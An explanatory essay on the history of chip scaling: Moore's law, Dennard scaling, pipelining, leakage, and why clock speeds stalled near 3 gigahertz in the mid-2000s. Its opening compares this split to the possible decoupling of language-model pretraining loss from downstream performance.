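# When chip density, clock speed and power efficiency split apart, and what it suggests about neural scaling laws

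## Why transistor density, clock speed and power efficiency rose together, 1965 to 1999

For about thirty years, computer chips with smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy per operation. Transistor density (the number of transistors per unit of chip area) and clock speed (the number of cycles a processor runs per second, in megahertz or gigahertz) both rose exponentially, and looked like a single trend. In the mid-2000s, clock speed stalled at around 3 gigahertz while density kept rising, and power efficiency improved too slowly to keep up with the number of transistors that engineers could fit on a chip.

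A split of this kind is a decoupling, in which two quantities that had moved together stop doing so and one no longer predicts the other. Decoupling does the most damage when one of the quantities is a proxy, which people measure or forecast in place of the quantity they care about. Most people who bought a computer in 1995 cared about how quickly it ran their programs rather than how many transistors it had. The transistor count was a decent guide to speed because a particular piece of physics linked the two. One quantity predicts another only while the mechanism linking them holds, and a long record of both rising together does not show what that mechanism is or how much longer it will last.

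Language models have a similar pair of quantities, pretraining loss and downstream performance. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text held back from its training. Developers can forecast it with formulas based on the size of the model and the data and computation used to train it. Users want downstream performance, which is how well the model answers questions, writes code or does other tasks. Lower loss has usually come with better performance, much as denser chips were usually faster, and what could separate the two is an open question. Chip density and speed have already separated, and engineers understand the causes fairly well.

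### Switches, clocks and voltages

The transistor in a modern processor is an electrical switch. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel behind a very thin layer of insulator. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that a voltage on the gate creates an electric field that lets current through the channel, and that the channel closes without that voltage. The transistor turns on when the gate reaches its threshold voltage. The chip's circuits run at the supply voltage, which has to be well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly.

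Flipping a switch costs energy, because the circuit has to charge or discharge the gate and the wires attached to it. Capacitance, written C, is the amount of charge these parts hold per volt. The energy for each switching event is proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. If the circuit switches f times a second, then

power = C × V² × f.

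Only a fraction of a real chip's transistors switch in any one cycle. That fraction multiplies the result, but it cancels out when one compares a design with a smaller copy of itself. Transistors also leak a little current while they are off, but engineers could ignore this leakage for decades.

A processor works in step with a clock signal. During each cycle, signals pass through a chain of switches and must settle before the next cycle begins. Clock speed therefore depends on how fast each switch is and how many switches are in the chain. Smaller transistors make each switch faster but don't shorten the chain.

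Intel's 4004 of November 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors, ran at up to 740 kilohertz and used half a watt, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, which describes a database of 790 processors. Fifty years later the largest chips held 54 billion transistors, according to Jani's *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (2021).

### What Moore claimed, and what he did not

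Moore's law began as an argument about cost. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* in the magazine *Electronics*. Moore (1965) reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads its cost over more components, but a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it. Past some point, the spoiled chips cost more than the added components save. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between, which Moore put at 50 components per chip in 1965 and expected to reach about 1,000 by 1970. Because that number had roughly doubled every year, he projected 65,000 for 1975. He based this forecast on a graph with five points, as Mollick (2006) notes in a history of the law.

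Moore discussed speed in a separate passage of the article, headed "Heat problem". He asked whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip, and answered that a smaller structure can run "at higher speed for the same power per unit area". He argued for this physical claim in a few sentences and gave no rate of improvement. It could have turned out false even though his forecast of component counts came true.

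The forecast did well. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) counts nine doublings in the following decade instead of ten, and credits Carver Mead of Caltech with coining the name "Moore's law" a few years after that. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), a conference speech Moore gave after co-founding Intel, breaks the growth into factors. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to circuit and device cleverness, which meant wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore was counting components per chip, so bigger chips supplied part of the growth, though density supplied far more.

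Moore expected chip area and line widths to keep improving at the same pace. Gains from cleverness in design were limited, because once components cover nearly all of a chip's surface, there is no more unused space to reclaim. He estimated that cleverness could contribute one more factor of four, and concluded that the doubling of component counts would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade. Cleverness had contributed the most to growth over the preceding sixteen years, and Moore could see that it was nearly exhausted only by separating the causes, because the total followed a smooth line on a graph.

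However, Moore had based the remaining factor of four on a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, which failed because it was too sensitive to natural background radiation. According to Mollick, growth therefore slowed almost at once, instead of after five years, to the rate Moore had predicted.

Moore's law came to be popularly understood as a claim about performance. Mollick quotes a business and technology journal that defined it as chip performance doubling every eighteen months. Neither of Moore's forecasts was about performance, and he insisted that he had never said eighteen months, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019). Mollick argues that "Moore's law" is really a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, which helps to explain its reputation for accuracy. For a long time, confusing component counts with performance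 was easy and harmless, because a chip with twice the transistors was also much faster.

### Dennard's rules, step by step

The theory that linked density to speed came out of a search for cheap memory. In 1970 IBM's research division wanted something to fill the gap between cheap, slow magnetic disks and fast, expensive main memory. The goal was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousand times less than main memory cost at the time. Critchlow (1999), who headed the department that took on the job, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that it required shrinking the transistor about fivefold, to dimensions of one micrometre (µm, a thousandth of a millimetre). He and Robert Dennard, who managed a small group under him, decided to scale down a larger transistor that they understood well rather than design a new one from scratch. If the electric fields inside the small device were the same as in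 the large one, it ought to be just as reliable. A few days later Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen had derived the rest of the theory.

Dennard recalled that the audience laughed in 1972 when he said the device needed an insulator 200 ångströms (20 nanometres) thick. Many engineers then thought 1,000 ångströms was close to the thinnest practical.

Two years later, *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the full rules of what engineers now call Dennard scaling. Engineers divide every length in the device, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage, including the threshold, by a shrink factor, κ. They multiply the doping by κ. Doping is the concentration of impurities added to silicon to control how it conducts.

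An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, and both have fallen by κ, so the field is unchanged. The current falls by κ. Capacitance is proportional to area, which has fallen by κ², and inversely proportional to the thickness of the insulating gap, which has fallen by κ, so capacitance falls by κ. The time a circuit takes to switch is proportional to V × C / I, where C is the capacitance and I is the current, so it also falls by κ and the circuit can run κ times faster. The circuit's power, V × I, falls by κ², and so does its area, so the power given off per unit of area is unchanged. Dennard and colleagues concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, the cooling problem is "essentially unchanged".

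The group had derived the theory in a few days, and they tested it by making transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick, a fivefold reduction. They plotted current against voltage for each. When they reduced the voltage and current scales for the small device by five, the two sets of curves were nearly the same. They thought the current matched so closely partly by luck, because they were unsure of the channel length. Better measurements showed that heavier doping had reduced the mobility of the charge carriers by about ten percent.

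Chipmakers spread a fivefold shrink over several generations, introducing a new manufacturing process every two to three years. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical factor for one generation. That roughly doubles the density, since 1.4 squared is about 2. The other quantities change as follows.

| Quantity | Under Dennard's rules | With κ = 1.4 |
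|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | ÷ κ | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit area | × κ² | 1.96 |
| Capacitance, C | ÷ κ | 0.71 |
| Supply voltage, V | ÷ κ | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency, f | × κ | 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event, C × V² | ÷ κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor, C × V² × f | ÷ κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | 1.0 |

Density, speed and power efficiency rose together because one change to the transistors' geometry and voltage improved all three. Each transistor runs 40 percent faster on half the power, and twice as many fit into the same space, so the chip gets no hotter.

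The power saving in the table depends on lowering the voltage. If the manufacturer shrinks everything else but leaves the voltage alone, power per transistor is 0.71 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so it doesn't fall. With twice the transistors in the same area, the heat per unit of area doubles. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, the Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar (1999) found that a design moved to the next process uses the same power at constant voltage, and half as much if the voltage comes down with the dimensions. Data from Intel's own chips agreed. Manufacturers could therefore keep doubling density without lowering the supply voltage, but they could no longer raise the speed without also raising the heat per unit of area.

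### Half of the clock gains came from somewhere else

Chips never followed Dennard scaling exactly, and the difference is clearest in clock speed. Under the scaling rules, clock speed should rise by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, but Borkar plotted the frequencies at which Intel introduced its processors and found that they had doubled every generation.

Most of the difference came from pipelining. A pipelined processor splits each instruction into stages and works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. A deeper pipeline, one with more stages, does less work in each stage, so signals pass through fewer switches per cycle and the clock can run faster even if the transistors are no better. Intel's pipelines grew from two stages in the 80386 of 1985 to more than thirty in the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 two decades later.

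In *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues separated the contributions of faster transistors and pipeline design to clock speed. They expressed the clock period of seven generations of Intel processors in standard gate delays, where one delay is the time an inverter, the simplest logic gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. Faster transistors shorten the clock period and the gate delay alike, so any fall in the number of delays per cycle has to come from the design. Over twelve years, clock speed rose about 60-fold, from 33 megahertz to 2 gigahertz. The number of gate delays per cycle fell from 84 to 12, a factor of 7, while smaller transistors, with features down from 1,000 to 130 nanometres, accounted for a factor of 8. Per generation, transistors and pipeline design each raised clock speed roughly 1.4-fold, which together about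 doubled it.

The division is less exact than it looks, because Hrishikesh and colleagues did not measure gate delays. They assumed that delay shrinks in proportion to gate length, so the factor of 8 follows almost automatically from the feature sizes. Other evidence points the same way. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* gives the historic improvement in transistor speed as 17 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of a little under 1.4 over two years. Danowitz and colleagues, using the same unit of gate delay, estimated that processors of the early 2010s would have run at about 500 megahertz if clocks had kept pace only with gate speed. They actually ran at several gigahertz. However, TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*, which compares the fastest chips of successive manufacturing processes, finds that longer pipelines had no very strong effect. It uses the last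 chip made in each process, when manufacturers had fully tuned the process, and the steps between neighbouring chips are noisy, so a sevenfold change spread over twelve years could be hard to see in that comparison.

The gains from pipelining were limited because the processor has to store its intermediate results at the end of every stage, which takes a fixed amount of time however little work the stage has done. Hrishikesh and colleagues put this overhead at 1.8 gate delays. A deep pipeline also loses more work whenever the processor guesses wrongly which instruction comes next. In the researchers' simulations, programs that work mainly on whole numbers ran fastest at about 7.8 gate delays per cycle, including overhead. Processors had already gone from 84 gate delays per cycle to 12. The researchers concluded that further pipelining could at most double the performance of such programs.

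Moore had found something similar in the component counts of 1975. In both cases, a curve that was straight on a logarithmic plot for a decade or more had separate causes, one that could continue and another that was nearly exhausted.

### Fifteen years at five volts

Supply voltage departed from the rules even further. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reviewed twenty years of microprocessors and found that the supply stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from the 2 µm process of the early 1980s to the 0.5 µm process of the mid-1990s. Critchlow estimates that the industry as a whole stayed at 5 volts for 15 years or more.

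Chipmakers stayed at 5 volts so that new chips would work alongside an older and very popular family of 5-volt logic chips. When engineers began to discuss 3.3 volts seriously in the mid-1980s, systems and marketing people resisted because the industry had invested heavily in 5-volt parts. Chipmakers also had a technical reason to keep the higher voltage, since it makes circuits faster.

During the 1980s chipmakers kept heat tolerable by moving from nMOS circuits, in which many gates draw current even when idle, to CMOS, in which a gate draws current mainly when it switches. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a comparable nMOS one. This one-time saving was large enough that manufacturers could leave the voltage unchanged.

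After the mid-1990s the voltage did come down, but accounts differ on how fast. Horowitz and colleagues describe it as falling in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre process. Danowitz and colleagues, who also include Mark Horowitz, fitted a curve to a larger set of processors and found that the voltage fell only with about the square root of feature size. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the starting point, since a line that begins at 5 volts has further to fall than one that begins at 3.3. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) also reports the square-root relation, over many generations of high-performance chips. *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond* (Iwai, 2009) gives figures that fit it over a longer period. In the thirty years from 1970, gate lengths shrank a hundredfold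 and supply voltages only tenfold. Clock frequencies rose a thousandfold, while Dennard's rules would give a hundredfold rise for such a shrink.

These departures change the calculation for each generation. If voltage scales with the square root of feature size, V² falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. If clock speed also doubles, power per transistor is multiplied by 0.71 (capacitance) × 0.71 (V²) × 2 (clock speed), or about 1. With twice as many transistors per unit of area, power density doubles.

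The measured rise was large, though not quite that steep. Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and 2005, and they attribute this mainly to design changes made for performance, such as deeper pipelines. Danowitz and colleagues find a rise of more than 32-fold from the 80386 to 2005. They estimate that it should have been about 200-fold, but designers held it down with measures such as clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of the chip. Borkar noted in 1999 that chips made in the 0.6 µm process had already passed the power density of a hot plate.

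Dimensions and voltage fell together, as in the textbook picture, for fairly few of these years. Mayberry (2007), an Intel research director, said in the talk *CMOS is dead … Long live CMOS!* that "simple" scaling had lasted about ten years. For the rest of the period, density and speed rose together partly because early chips gave off little heat. A processor that gives off half a watt can produce many times more heat before anyone has to redesign the computer around it, and designers used up that margin along with the gains from pipelining.

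### The exceptions in the 1974 paper

Dennard and his co-authors noted exceptions to their rules, including wires. When a wire's width, thickness and length all shrink by a factor of κ, its resistance rises by the same factor, and signals take as long to travel along it as before, while the transistors at either end get faster. In 1974 this was a minor problem with known workarounds, such as wider power lines.

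The other exception had no such remedy. A transistor does not shut off completely below its threshold voltage. The current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the size of the device. A lower threshold therefore leaves more leakage, the current that flows when the transistor should be off. Dennard and colleagues considered restoring the proportions by cooling the chip, dividing its absolute temperature by κ too. Their fivefold shrink would have required about 60 kelvin, which would have changed how charge moves through the silicon enough to upset the other rules. For devices that work at room temperature, they wrote, "one must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired".

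They saw this as a concern chiefly for small memory circuits, which need very low leakage. It mattered little for logic chips while thresholds were high. The large transistor in their experiment had a threshold of about 2 volts, and the scaled-down one about 0.4. In 1999 Borkar assumed a threshold of 0.45 volts for Intel's 0.25 µm process. Critchlow wrote the same year that thresholds do not scale well when the supply voltage is below about 1.5 volts. The newest chips then in development ran at 1.8 volts.

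## Warnings and forecasts before the break, 1999 to 2004

Each time chipmakers lowered the supply voltage, the chip became slower unless they lowered the threshold voltage too. But each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold raised leakage roughly tenfold.

Dennard's 1974 scaling rules were the same for every chip. *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power* (Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, 1995), a guide to the next ten years of logic chips, instead described two scenarios, one for the highest speed and one for low power, and emphasised the choice of supply voltage.

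Between 1999 and 2004, engineers published several sound arguments that clock speeds could not keep doubling every two years. During the same period, the industry published forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 gigahertz, and some people contributed to both the arguments and the forecasts.

### Gelsinger on power

In February 2001, Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, warned about heat in a keynote to a conference of circuit engineers in San Francisco. The accompanying paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), extended four trends to 2008: transistor counts and clock frequency would each double every two years, chip area would grow by 14 percent every two years, and supply voltage would fall only a little. The resulting chips would use far too much power to be practical, so "business as usual" would not work.

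On stage, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, he said that nobody wants to take a nuclear reactor onto a plane in a laptop, and that he didn't think engineers knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip. He acknowledged that Intel had given up efficiency for frequency by building deeper pipelines and "big fat transistors", but he did not think these had been bad decisions.

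Gelsinger's paper also explained why bigger processor cores were a poor use of power. His colleague Fred Pollack had observed that a new core design takes about twice the area of its predecessor in the same manufacturing process and runs about 1.4 times as fast. Performance therefore grows with roughly the square root of area. Two smaller processors on one chip could nearly double the work done on jobs that divide easily, such as database transactions. Gelsinger recommended this design, along with larger on-chip memories, special-purpose circuits and multithreading, which makes one processor appear to software as two.

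However, Gelsinger ended the paper by predicting that a microprocessor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. He did not say what voltage or how much power such a chip would need.

The prediction was lower than the trend. Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz in 2000, and if clock speeds had doubled every two years, they would have reached 48 gigahertz by 2010. An earlier forecast had been much too cautious. In 1989 Gelsinger and other Intel engineers predicted that the microprocessor of 2000 would run at over 250 megahertz, about a sixth of the Pentium 4's speed.

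Gelsinger also credited better manufacturing with a factor of about 13 in the previous decade's 50-fold rise in frequency, and processor design with a factor of only 4. Hrishikesh and colleagues found a nearly even split. By Gelsinger's figures, most of the growth came from manufacturing improvements that looked likely to continue, which may have made 20 gigahertz seem more reachable.

### A slowdown predicted from wires

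In 2000, *Clock Rate versus IPC*, by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, predicted a much sharper slowdown. Processor performance had been growing by 50 to 60 percent a year, and the paper concluded that conventional designs would improve by at most 12.5 percent a year. Performance is clock speed multiplied by instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions a processor completes in each clock cycle. The paper argued that designers would soon be able to raise one only by lowering the other.

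They started with the wires, using dimensions and materials from the 1999 industry roadmap for seven manufacturing processes, from 250 nanometres in 1997 to 35 nanometres in 2014. They calculated resistance per millimetre as the metal's resistivity divided by the product of the wire's width and height. To find capacitance, they simulated the electric field around a wire with close neighbours. From the oldest process to the newest, resistance per millimetre in the top wiring layer rose about 20-fold, while capacitance hardly changed.

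Designers can partly compensate by cutting a long wire into segments and putting a repeater, a small amplifying circuit, between them. The delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of its square. Even with ideally placed repeaters, the time to cross 5 millimetres would rise from 170 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in 1997 to 390 in 2014, while the standard gate delay would fall from 90 picoseconds to 12.6. The crossing would therefore go from about two gate delays to about 31.

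Signals would therefore reach less and less of the chip in one clock cycle. In the 35-nanometre chip, a signal could reach 1.4 percent of the area in a cycle of 16 gate delays, and less than 0.4 percent in a cycle of 8. Chipmakers could keep adding transistors, but a single core could not reach most of them in time to use them.

The second model estimated how long a processor takes to read its internal memories, such as the cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) and the queue of instructions waiting to run. Larger memories take longer to read. In the 35-nanometre process, reading a 64-kilobyte cache would take three cycles at the slowest clock the researchers considered and seven at the fastest.

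Finally, they simulated a processor much like Compaq's Alpha 21264, one of the fastest of its day, running 18 standard benchmark programs for 500 million instructions each. They tried clock cycles of 16 and 8 gate delays, and the roadmap's clock targets, which came to 5.9 gate delays by 2014. They thought the industry was "highly unlikely" to reach those targets, because adding two 64-bit numbers takes at least 5.5 gate delays. At each clock speed, they either kept the memories the same size and lengthened the pipeline to allow for the delay, or shrank the memories to keep the pipeline short. Their results for the 35-nanometre chip were as follows.

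| Clock speed | Gate delays per cycle | Instructions per cycle, longer pipeline | Billion instructions per second, longer pipeline | Billion instructions per second, smaller memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 GHz | 16 | 1.06 | 5.25 | 6.42 |
| 9.9 GHz | 8 | 0.63 | 6.23 | 6.28 |
| 13.5 GHz | 5.9 | 0.48 | 6.49 | 6.04 |

The fastest clock was nearly three times as fast as the slowest, but performance differed little because the processor completed fewer instructions per cycle at higher clock speeds. The 250-nanometre baseline ran 0.87 billion instructions a second. The best improvement was about 7.4-fold over seventeen years, or 12.5 percent a year. Growth of 55 percent a year would have given a 1,720-fold improvement over the same period.

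Agarwal and colleagues made generous assumptions about wire materials and ignored the time pipeline stages lose storing results, so they expected real chips of this kind to do worse. But they simulated only conventional designs with one large core, and their figure of 12.5 percent does not apply to the design they recommended, a chip divided into separate regions that communicate explicitly.

The researchers were right that rapid growth was about to end, but their model did not include power. They projected that the clock would keep rising by 12 to 19 percent a year and reach at least 5 gigahertz in 2014. Heat stopped it at around 3 gigahertz about a decade earlier, before the wires had become the main obstacle. The repeaters they proposed for slow wires would also have made the heat worse, because repeaters use power.

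### How deep a pipeline is worth building

Two years later, several of the same researchers asked how much further deeper pipelines could usefully raise the clock. Hrishikesh and colleagues found that programs working mainly on whole numbers performed best with a cycle of 7.8 gate delays, which corresponds to 3.6 gigahertz in a 100-nanometre process. Scientific programs that work through long lists of numbers could use a faster clock, about 4.8 gigahertz, because their instructions seldom depend on one another.

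The returns from doing less work in each pipeline stage shrank well before the optimum. In a simpler simulated processor that runs instructions strictly in order, cutting the useful work per stage from 10 gate delays to 6 raised the clock speed by 50 percent but performance by only 9 percent.

Sprangle and Carmean, of Intel's Pentium architecture group, were more optimistic. In *Increasing Processor Performance by Implementing Deeper Pipelines* (2002), they argued that deeper pipelines could keep raising performance, starting from a processor like the Pentium 4. The largest performance loss from deepening the pipeline came from wrong guesses about which way a program would branch, so better guessing would allow a longer pipeline.

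Both groups were looking for the highest performance. At IBM, Srinivasan and colleagues (2002) considered power as well in *Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance*, using equations for how energy use changes with pipeline depth. With power included, the best clock cycle was about 18 gate delays long. On the transistors that Hrishikesh and colleagues assumed, that is about 1.6 gigahertz instead of 3.6.

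Intel's 2-gigahertz processors already had a cycle of about 12 gate delays. The best cycle for performance alone was about 8, so there was still room to shorten it. But the best cycle was 18 when power also counted, which meant Intel's was already too short. The exact figure of 18 depends on how much weight one gives to power, but the gap between 8 and 18 is too large for that choice to explain all of it.

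### The Red Brick Wall and the clock targets

The chip industry published its shared expectations in a roadmap that looked fifteen years ahead. An American trade association started it in 1992, and it became international in the late 1990s. For the 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), 839 experts from five regions contributed to tables of what each technology would have to achieve and when.

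The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors coloured a table cell red if nobody knew how to manufacture what it called for, and it called a concentration of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition placed the wall at the 100-nanometre process, due in 2005. The 2001 edition said that the industry could reach it as early as 2003. The date moved forward because the industry was shrinking its transistors faster than planned.

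The Red Brick Wall was mainly a warning about density. The ITRS described it as something that could block further scaling "as predicted by Moore's Law", but density kept rising. The warning was meant to direct research money at the red cells so that they would turn yellow and then white, so the continued rise doesn't make it a mistake. Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, gives an alternative definition in the slides *ITRS-2001 Overview*, where a red brick is something that requires billions of dollars in research and development.

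The same edition set rising targets for clock speed. The table below lists them with the roadmap's supply voltages and power limits, and with the threshold voltages and leakage from Kahng's slides. All figures are for high-performance processors.

| | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
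| Threshold voltage (V) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Leakage (µA per µm of transistor width) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Maximum power (W) | 130 | 160 | 190 | 218 | 251 | 288 |

These targets were higher than the ones Agarwal and colleagues had called highly unlikely. Those earlier targets, from the 1999 edition, were 10 gigahertz for 2011 and 13.5 gigahertz for 2014.

The threshold row shows how the authors dealt with the problem Dennard noted in 1974. According to Kahng, they wanted transistor speed to keep improving at its historical rate of 17 percent a year. That required strong current at ever lower supply voltages, so they let the threshold fall almost to zero and accepted the leakage. In the 2001 column, a transistor passes about 90,000 times as much current when it is on as when it is off. By 2016 the ratio is about 150. For battery-powered chips, the authors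 fixed leakage at a low level and accepted slower transistors. The two choices are much like the two scenarios of 1995.

The clock and power rows fit together poorly, as a rough calculation shows. Between 2001 and 2007, the clock rises fourfold, while the lower supply voltage reduces V² to about 0.4 of its 2001 value. The ITRS forecasts that the number of transistors on a processor will double every three years, so by 2007 there would be four times as many, each with about half the capacitance. Switching power would then be 4 × 0.4 × 4 × 0.5, or about 3.2 times its 2001 level, before counting any leakage, but the power limit rises by less than half.

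In *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002) explained that planners had treated past clock trends as requirements for future transistors, which led to high leakage and extremely thin insulators. They projected that if designers kept building processors from such transistors in the usual way, by 2016 power would exceed what a chip's package could handle by a factor of more than 25. The six authors, three of whom worked at Intel, expected future processors to have several cores, partly to save power.

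Kahng's slides also state that clock frequency can no longer double with each process, because half of that growth had come from doing less work per cycle and a practical core needs about 14 to 16 gate delays per cycle. Yet the frequency target more than doubles between the 130-nanometre process of 2001 and the 90-nanometre process of 2004, then grows about 1.7-fold per process.

### Where the 10 gigahertz claims came from

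The best-known clock speed forecast for Intel's chips from these years was 10 gigahertz, and it has at least two origins. One is a review in AnandTech, a computer hardware website, from around the launch of the Pentium 4 in 2000. The reviewer noted that Intel's previous core design had started at 150 megahertz and was on its way to about 1.3 gigahertz, nearly nine times faster, and reasoned that NetBurst, the Pentium 4's new design, could improve by a similar factor and reach 8 to 10 gigahertz within five years. This forecast assumed a supply voltage of about 0.85 volts. The ITRS target for 2005, published a year later, was 5.2 gigahertz.

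The other is a statement by Intel, available here only second-hand. In a retrospective from about 2005, AnandTech quotes Intel as reporting "positive indications to be able to take Netburst to the 10 GHz space" at its spring 2002 developer forum, where it also demonstrated a 4-gigahertz chip. The article doesn't name the speaker, and the quotation gives no date for reaching 10 gigahertz. The article also quotes an Intel press release from autumn 2002, when Paul Otellini, then a senior Intel executive, demonstrated a Pentium 4 at 4.7 gigahertz and the company said it intended to keep its lead in "raw speed".

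The prediction of 10 gigahertz by 2005 comes from the reviewer, and Intel does not promise it in either source. The most ambitious figure in a text signed by an Intel executive is Gelsinger's 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010, about twice the roadmap's target for that year.

The demonstrations were weaker evidence than they looked, because a company can pick an unusually good chip to show and cool it far better than a desktop computer would. Even if a few transistors can switch at 4.7 gigahertz, a manufacturer may not be able to sell millions of such chips within an ordinary computer's limits on heat and price.

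### How Intel could hold both views

Some of the published warnings came from within Intel. Gelsinger put the power problem and the 20-gigahertz forecast in the same paper, and Intel engineers helped write the roadmap summary that warned of a 25-fold excess. The published record does not show how Intel's managers weighed those warnings when they approved products, so any explanation of the company's behaviour is partly inference.

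A likely reason is that people worked to different deadlines. Gelsinger's power projections ran to 2008, and the 25-fold excess was for 2016. Designers of the next Pentium needed only one or two more increases in clock speed, and the pipeline studies suggested that these would still improve performance somewhat. For the marketing department, gigahertz was a number that Intel led on and buyers could easily compare. Each group could act sensibly on its own schedule while the company kept committing itself to faster clocks.

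The warnings were easier to overlook because the roadmap was unclear about whether its numbers were predictions or targets. Its foreword says that the document "predicts the main trends", but its introduction calls the numbers "targets" and says it would be a serious mistake to treat them as "on the road to sure implementation". Kahng lists "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the project's tensions.

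The roadmap's coordinators also deliberately raised the targets. They described their top-level tables as a "top-down business incentive" to counter the specialists' tendency to be conservative. The 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, based those tables on the most optimistic of three scenarios for shrinking features. Ambitious targets help equipment and materials suppliers prepare in time, but they are a poor guide to what will probably happen. A clock speed in the table was what the industry would need to stay on its historical trend, so treating it as a forecast meant assuming that someone would solve the power problem.

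Recent experience also favoured the optimists. Intel's 1989 forecast had been far too low, and the 130-nanometre process arrived in 2001, a year earlier than the 1999 roadmap had expected. In November 2002 Intel introduced a 3.06-gigahertz Pentium 4, whose clock speed almost exactly matched the roadmap's target for 2003.

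## Why clock speeds stopped rising and what chipmakers did, 2004 to 2006

Intel doubled the Pentium 4's clock speed in two years, but over the next two and a half years it rose by only 25 percent, to 3.8 gigahertz, according to AnandTech's *The brakes on CPU power*. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors but could no longer lower the supply voltage in proportion, because leakage had grown too large.

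### How current leaks

When a transistor is off, an energy barrier keeps electrons from flowing from the source to the drain. But electrons have a spread of energies at any temperature, and a few always have enough to spill over the barrier. Engineers call this subthreshold leakage. For a transistor with no voltage on its gate, the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) relates it to the threshold voltage, Vth, roughly as follows:

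leakage = I₀ × e^(−Vth / (α × kT/q)).

Here I₀ is about 1 microampere per micrometre of transistor width. The term kT/q is the electrons' heat energy expressed as a voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The factor α, usually about 1.3, accounts for the gate's imperfect control over the barrier. With these values, leakage rises tenfold when the threshold falls by 78 millivolts at room temperature, or by 96 millivolts in a chip at 100 °C, which is close to the engineers' rule of thumb of 100 millivolts.

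The current through a transistor that is on depends roughly on the difference between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage, so lowering only the supply slows the chip. Suppose a chip has a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts. Dennard's rules divide both by 1.4 in the next generation, which leaves a difference of 0.64 volts. If engineers lower only the supply, the difference is 0.56 volts, and the transistor carries about 13 percent less current than it would under Dennard's rules. If they also lower the threshold, leakage rises about sevenfold in one generation.

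This was a good trade while thresholds were high. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 volts, which was typical in earlier decades, to 0.4 multiplies leakage by about 10,000, but leakage started so small that the increase hardly mattered. Going from 0.4 to 0.2 volts multiplies it by only another 100, but the resulting leakage can be a large share of the chip's power.

Two other kinds of leakage come mainly from quantum tunnelling, in which electrons pass through a barrier they lack the energy to climb. According to a commenter on the forecasting essay *Model Combination and Adjustment*, gate-oxide leakage flows from the gate through the thin insulator into the silicon below, and junction leakage flows from the source and drain into the body of the chip. Gate-oxide leakage becomes significant when the insulator is less than about seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code. In 2007 chipmakers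 reduced this leakage by changing to insulators such as hafnium oxide, which give the gate the same control over the channel at a greater thickness.

No new material could do the same for subthreshold leakage, which Horowitz and colleagues described in 2005 as still the largest kind of leakage in most devices. The National Research Council noted that any switch that works by raising and lowering an energy barrier has this problem, including transistors made from nanotubes or graphene.

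Some leakage is worth accepting because a lower threshold permits a lower supply voltage at the same speed, which saves switching energy. Horowitz and colleagues report that total power is lowest when leakage power is about 30 percent of switching power. Beyond that point, lowering the threshold adds more leakage power than it saves in switching power. High-performance chips reached this point between the 180- and 90-nanometre processes, and supply voltages then stayed at around 1 volt.

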